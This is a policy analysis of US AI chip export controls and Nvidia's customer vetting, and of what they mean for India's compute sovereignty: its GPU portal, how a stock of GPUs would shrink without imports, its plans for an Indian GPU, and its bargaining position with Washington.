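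Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia builds a white list*, cited a Financial Times report that Nvidia, under pressure from Washington, had more than halved the number of Asian customers cleared to buy its AI chips. The company had reportedly drawn up a list of approved buyers in the region and tightened its checks in Singapore, Malaysia and Japan, where cases of diversion to China had been most common. Excluded companies could reapply after making changes.

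India was not among the countries where Nvidia had concentrated its checks. India's largest buyers do not seem to have lost access, since Business Standard's *Nvidia sits at the heart of India's AI plans* (2026) still described Nvidia's chips that November as the basis of projects by Reliance, Yotta and the engineering group Larsen & Toubro. A smaller reseller might have more trouble. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, an Indian company could have read in a public document how many chips it might import and how to apply for more, whereas a company that fails a supplier's private vetting has much less guidance.

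### The licence requirement of November 2026

On 16 November BIS issued a rule against Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centres. The Straits Times' *US to curb China's access to AI chips* (2026) reported that companies in Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia and Brazil would have to apply for US licences for the most advanced chips. The requirement also covers re-exports, which are shipments to those countries from places outside the US, according to Webindia123's *US tightens export controls on advanced AI chips* (2026). India is not one of the five countries.

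Within days, Nvidia told server makers such as Dell and Supermicro to stop deliveries to the four Asian countries, according to Free Press Journal's *Nvidia Halts AI Server Shipments To 4 South-East Asian Countries*, which cited the Financial Times. Cloud companies there had 90 days to get a licence, and one executive complained that nobody knew how to apply.

Some Indian orders may pass through these countries, and confusion is most likely over Singapore. Nvidia booked $104 billion of revenue through its subsidiary there in 2025, including some sales to Taiwan and China, so an invoice from Singapore does not mean the server was ever there. If a server does pass through on its way to India, US export rules generally treat the shipment as an export to India, so it should not need one of the new licences. It is less clear whether chips sent to Malaysia to be built into servers need one. The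 orders that Nvidia stopped came from buyers in the four countries, and by early December there were no reports of servers for India being held up.

Another part of the rule applies directly to Indian data centres. Faisal (2026), in *Nvidia Now Demands Customer Lists From Neoclouds Before Handing Over GPUs*, reported that any overseas data centre needs a US licence if it supplies more than 12 million points of processing performance to companies with headquarters in China. If these points are TPP, the limit equals about 760 H100s. Data centres already above it have until 17 February 2027. The portal's subsidised users are Indian, so the limit matters only for capacity that its suppliers rent out commercially. However, a single large Chinese customer would be enough to exceed it.

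This also weakens the suggestion in the Hindi newspaper Patrika (2026) that the restrictions on South-East Asia could help India become a global data-centre hub, with Reliance, Adani and Tata all building large AI projects. Chinese customers created much of the demand in Malaysia and Indonesia, and Indian data centres could not take over that business at scale without a licence of their own. India could more plausibly attract customers from other countries who no longer want to depend on data centres in South-East Asia.

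Nvidia's own conditions go further than the licence requirement. In early November, Nvidia was already asking its data-centre partners to sell at least 51% of their services to non-Chinese firms, according to Stan's *Nvidia tells cloud partners to cap Chinese business at 49%, FT reports* (2026). Faisal, citing The Information, reported that Nvidia now wants a list of customers and their capacity needs before it allocates chips to specialist GPU cloud companies (neoclouds). It can also take chips back if a data centre falls behind schedule. Prokerala's *Nvidia tightens checks on overseas AI chips* (2026) added that certain neoclouds outside the United States will have to run software that verifies where their chips are, so that BIS can audit them.

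Yotta and E2E both fit the description of a neocloud. If Nvidia applies these conditions in India, both companies will have to disclose their customers before they can get chips for the 10,000-GPU round, even though the US government does not require a licence to ship those chips.

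## Does compute at home protect India against a cut in supply?

By December 2026, US controls had kept few chips, if any, from the portal. Many Indian politicians, officials and business leaders still want protection against a future restriction. They argue that India can get it by keeping more AI capacity at home, which would remain useful if foreign suppliers cut India off. But they disagree about what India should have. Some want a large stock of imported GPUs, some want India to design its own GPU, and others want Indian companies to train their own AI models.

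### Who makes the argument

Most of the IndiaAI Mission's hardware money goes towards imported GPUs. At the AI summit in New Delhi in February 2026, the government announced a target of 100,000 GPUs by the end of the year, according to *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie India essay collection. The portal had 38,231 GPUs in March, and in October officials were still preparing a round for 10,000 more. The government will almost certainly miss the target unless it also counts GPUs in private data centres. Even then it might fall short, since *Modi's high-stakes push for sovereign AI faces reality check* (2026), a June Bloomberg report in ThePrint, put the whole country's stock at fewer than 80,000 high-end GPUs.

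Abhishek Singh, the first chief executive of the IndiaAI Mission, told Bloomberg that sovereign AI (AI that a country controls itself) was "as strategic as atomic energy or space technology". Yotta's chief executive compared foreign AI companies to the East India Company, which took Indian cotton and sold cloth back to Indians. His complaint is mainly about who profits from Indian data, and Yotta would gain if work moved from foreign clouds to Indian ones.

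The government pointed to its subsidies for Indian chip design in its March 2025 answer to MPs. Vaishnaw, the IT minister, talked that year about developing Indian GPUs by 2029. Takshashila Institution's *What the Repeal of the US AI Diffusion Framework Means for India* suggested that developing them could be a response to American attempts to control the technology.

The case for Indian models gained support in 2026, when the government chose 12 companies to build foundation models under the Mission, as Outlook Business reported. Supporters of this approach got their best example in June, from a US order.

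### The restrictions of June 2026

Anthropic, an American AI company, had already excluded India from an earlier model. In April 2026 it gave Claude Mythos Preview, which was unusually good at finding weaknesses in software, to about 40 organisations. *Build, Not Buy* (Bhandari, 2026), a Carnegie India article, reports that all but one were American. India sought access, and its finance minister, Nirmala Sitharaman, called the challenge "unprecedented", according to TechRepublic's *India's Sovereign AI Push Runs Into US Model Access Limits*.

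On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5, which had strong safeguards, was open to the public, while Mythos 5, which had fewer, went only to partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later the US government ordered the company to suspend access to both for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) said the order covered the company's own foreign employees but did not affect its other models.

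| | Fable 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Released on 9 June to | The public | Glasswing partners |
| Switched off on 12 June for | All users | All users |
| First restored | 1 July, worldwide | 26 June, selected US organisations |
| Status in India in early July | Available | Not available |

Americans lost access too, because Anthropic had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. India was not the target. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic tested the method and found that weaker models could identify the same software vulnerabilities.

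The controls lasted 18 days, according to Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026). More than 100 American companies and federal agencies regained Mythos 5 first, Bove (2026) reported in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*. Accounts differ on whether India had access to Mythos before the order. Chowdhury (2026), in the Economic Times podcast *Mythos Blocked*, said that India had just gained access through Glasswing when the order came. Gupta (2026), in the Financial Express report *India builds AI fallback amid US export curbs*, described India as still seeking access in July. Gupta's account fits better with the statement by S. Krishnan, the top civil servant at MeitY, that India was exploring participation.

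The AI Diffusion Rule would have controlled exports of some models' weights (their trained parameters). The June order went further by stopping people from using a model over the internet, even though its weights stayed with Anthropic. The US government also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners, according to Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*.

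Indian business leaders differed in their responses. The Next Web's *Anthropic's model shutdown just handed India's sovereign AI movement its strongest argument* reported that Mohandas Pai, a technology investor, wanted a fund of ₹50,000 crore a year, nearly five times the Mission's entire budget. Sridhar Vembu, founder of the software company Zoho, preferred smaller and open-source models, including Chinese ones. Hemant Mohapatra, a venture capitalist, replied that talent and access to compute mattered more than capital.

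After raising the matter with US officials in Washington, Krishnan said "we can't have abrupt cut-offs", according to ANI's *US-India AI Talks* (2026). He said the Americans had explained how they would ensure that "for trusted partners, access will not be an issue". Jacob Helberg, the US under secretary for economic affairs, was more guarded and spoke of "a gradual measured approach" to releasing Anthropic's models. Neither man announced a written guarantee.

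By July MeitY was testing critical government software with other models, which Krishnan rated at 60–70% of Mythos's ability. If those are American models that the ministry reaches over the internet, a broader order could cut off access to them as well.

### What GPUs in India would preserve

A stock of GPUs protects India best against a limit on new chip sales. GPUs already in Indian data centres would keep running, so existing users might notice little at first. But India could not expand its stock, buy newer chips or replace those that wear out.

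Suppose that imports stop completely, that each GPU lasts five years, and that the ages of the portal's 38,231 GPUs are evenly spread. One-fifth of the original stock would then retire each year:

| Years without imports | GPUs left |
|---|---|
| 0 | 38,231 |
| 1 | 30,585 |
| 2 | 22,939 |
| 3 | 15,292 |
| 4 | 7,646 |
| 5 | 0 |

After three years, two-fifths of the GPUs, or about 15,300, would remain. This assumes that each GPU lasts five years. The government's plan to buy five years of GPU time suggests that officials expect chips to last at least that long. The GPUs' ages are probably not evenly spread, because Indian companies acquired many of them within a few years of each other, so the number would fall more slowly at first and then faster. Companies may also not have installed every GPU in the official total, and a cut might stop the rest from arriving.

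Even so, the restrictions India has faced so far have been much shorter than three years. BIS withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule after four months, and the order on Fable 5 lasted less than three weeks. A stock that shrinks over several years could outlast a dispute of that length and give India time to negotiate.

The cloud companies own this stock, however, and can rent their GPUs to other customers once their empanelment ends. In a shortage, commercial customers would probably pay far more than the portal's prices. The GPUs would remain in India, but startups and researchers could lose access to them unless the government had a longer contract or was willing to compel the owners to keep supplying them.

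Losing access to a foreign cloud is a separate problem, because it can happen without any limit on chips. In 2025 Microsoft cited sanctions when it blocked Nayara Energy, a Russian-backed Indian refiner, from data on its cloud. The standoff lasted a week, and Abhishek Singh called it "a reality check". According to ThePrint, roughly a third of Indian government systems run on foreign clouds, and Amazon hosts DigiLocker, the government's store of digital identity documents.

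A service like DigiLocker mainly needs ordinary servers, storage and a copy of its data, so GPUs in an Indian company's data centre would not restore it. Those GPUs could preserve AI work if the user had kept the data and the model outside the foreign cloud. The portal is partly exposed because some suppliers resell access to Amazon's chips, which Amazon could presumably withdraw. Much of the new capacity planned in India has the same weakness. The companies that announced over $200 billion of AI investment around the February summit include Google, Microsoft and Amazon, and Bloomberg expected foreign cloud providers to build and operate most of the capacity. The Lowy Institute argues that moving infrastructure into the country cannot deliver digital sovereignty by itself.

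In the June episode, Indian GPUs could not have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic kept the weights, but they could have run a substitute whose weights were already in India. Sarvam, a startup in Bengaluru, has released an open model with 105 billion parameters. At two bytes per parameter, its weights need 210 gigabytes of memory, which three H100s can provide at 80 gigabytes each. A standard server with eight H100s would leave ample room for users' requests, so a few thousand GPUs could run many copies.

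Hardware is therefore a small obstacle to running a substitute, and quality is a larger one. The Next Web judged that Sarvam was not close to matching Fable 5. Gupta reported that some Indian companies were already evaluating Chinese open-weight models, such as GLM-5.2 and Qwen. Nobody can switch off a copy that a company has downloaded, although a later version might not be released openly.

A cut in spare parts, drivers (the software through which a computer controls its GPU) or software updates would damage the existing stock. Most developers also depend on CUDA, Nvidia's software for programming its chips. Installed copies of the drivers and CUDA would normally keep working, but operators would gradually lose security fixes and support for newer AI software. Operators could strip broken machines for parts, but the stock would then shrink faster than in the example above.

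The United States could also gain more direct ways to monitor or restrict chips after export. In 2025 American lawmakers proposed the Chip Security Act, which would require advanced chips to track and report their location. Takshashila criticised proposals for hardware that restricts what a chip can do. If US companies built such restrictions into future GPUs, buying more of them would give India much less protection.

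### American technology and the Indian GPU

Critics of the portal point out that its chips and their software are American. *Build, Not Buy* argues that buying compute is not the same as building a capability, and that Indian policy papers mostly treat compute as something to buy. An opinion article in Rising Kashmir similarly argues that Indian engineers who train Indian models on Indian data are still learning to work within a foreign chip architecture.

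A company that uses temporary access to GPUs to train a model keeps the weights whatever happens to later chip shipments, and its engineers keep their experience. These lasting benefits, rather than the number of GPUs, are the best defence of the portal, but they depend on suitable developers getting enough GPUs. BharatGen, which plans a trillion-parameter Indian model, was still waiting for government-backed GPUs in June 2026.

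An Indian GPU would reduce India's dependence on American designers, but not soon. Vaishnaw's target of 2029 is still the latest official one reported. The Indian Institute of Technology Madras is developing a commercial processor at 7 nanometres, a relatively advanced manufacturing generation, but does not expect it before 2028. This processor would not necessarily replace an H100, because replacing one also requires software and very fast memory, in addition to a suitable design. In November 2026, Outlook India's *Nvidia Spy Row* (2026) still described domestic chip development as a long-term challenge.

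India would also need a factory to make its own GPUs. The country's first large commercial chip factory, at Dholera in Gujarat, was still arranging in July to install equipment from the Dutch company ASML, and it is not designed for 7-nanometre chips. A foreign factory would probably have to make the first Indian GPUs, using tools that may also be under US export controls. Takshashila thought India had reason to develop a basic capability of its own, but that rapid success was highly unlikely because India relies on foreign machinery and software.

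### Idle GPUs and foreign customers

India does not use all the GPUs it has, which seems odd if supply is a strategic risk. Rhodium Group's *Hyperscaler Heaven?*, published in October 2026, called the country's compute "severely underutilized" despite subsidised prices. A senior official told Business Standard that there was "not enough uptake" and that the government would probably encourage the portal's suppliers to sell capacity to customers anywhere in the world. The suppliers had asked for this so that they could stay profitable until Indian demand grew. They would charge foreign customers more than the portal's prices.

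BharatGen's wait is consistent with this, because small users can leave many GPUs idle while a large developer lacks the money or official approval to get thousands of them together.

Spare capacity can serve as a reserve. If Indian users needed only half of the 38,231 GPUs, and demand stayed level, the shortage in the earlier example would begin after two and a half years without imports. Foreign sales could help pay for that reserve and keep suppliers in business. But capacity that a foreign customer has booked for several years is not available to Indian users at short notice. The government has not said whether it could reclaim such capacity in an emergency.

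An Indian supplier that filled its idle GPUs with Chinese work could also put its future chip supply at risk. Rhodium Group expected Chinese AI developers, who are short of compute, to be keen to rent India's excess as long as US rules on remote access had gaps. Such rentals could invite new US controls on Indian data centres, and the US government has already begun to close the gaps. Three weeks after Rhodium's report, BIS required overseas data centres to obtain licences for large sales of compute to Chinese companies. Carnegie Endowment (2026) reported that the House of Representatives had also passed a revised Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to cloud services.

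### Bargaining with Washington

Some analysts want India to make a cut less likely rather than prepare for one. In an essay for the Carnegie India collection by Singh and colleagues, Konark Bhandari recommends that India gain leverage by supplying things the AI industry needs. He suggests assembling, packaging and testing central processors, which is less demanding than making the most advanced GPUs. His *Build, Not Buy* adds advanced packaging, which joins several chips and their memory closely. He expects US export controls to interfere less with this work.

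Hosting compute for American companies could also give India some protection. Rhodium Group observed that American demand for compute exceeds American capacity, while India has land, new data centres and a large IT industry that can sell American AI abroad. In return, India is likely to insist on reliable access to the best models. A US administration that cut off India would then harm American companies too. Rhodium Group thought this arrangement would make it hard for India to stay neutral between the United States and China.

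India took a first step in February by signing Pax Silica, a US-led declaration on semiconductors, which Bhandari discussed in *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026). But the June order still applied to all foreign nationals, with no exception for partner countries. Nikhil Narendran, a technology lawyer, told the Financial Express that India should seek the same treatment as US allies, or at least published rules for trusted partners. Such rules would be more useful than the verbal assurance Krishnan received, although a national security order could still override them.

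### Did the withdrawal of the AI Diffusion Rule make India more independent?

The Takshashila Institution welcomed the rule's withdrawal as good for India's strategic autonomy. It thought the rule's chip limits were far above Indian demand, but worried that uncertainty over licences would drive talent and investment to countries with easier access. Since companies were now free to buy their own chips, it advised the government to reconsider its emphasis on procuring GPUs.

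Danish Faruqui, head of the advisory firm Fab Economics, saw a danger in the same freedom. He was commenting on the Trump administration's AI Action Plan of July 2025, which promoted American AI exports, not on the withdrawal itself. In *India's AI boom hides dependency risks under Trump deregulation*, an article for the Taiwanese technology publication DIGITIMES, Thomas quotes his view that easier access would help Asian countries for three to five years, but would weaken their urgency to develop their own chips and models over seven to ten years. Faruqui's firm advises on chip factories and data centres, so it has a commercial interest in investment in both.

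Both views can be right because they concern different periods. Indian cloud companies became free to choose how many chips to buy, and they kept buying American designs. Keeping the rule is less likely to have produced an Indian GPU much sooner, given the obstacles in manufacturing and software. Faruqui's warning is more convincing for models, which Indian companies can already train and which the government began to support more heavily while chips were easy to import.

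India's gain in autonomy may also be reversible. In *Build, Not Buy*, Bhandari asks what would happen if a future US administration brought the framework back. He cites a decision by the Government Accountability Office, which audits the US government for Congress, that the rescission announcement counts as a rule. Under that decision, the administration must submit the rescission to Congress before it can formally take effect.
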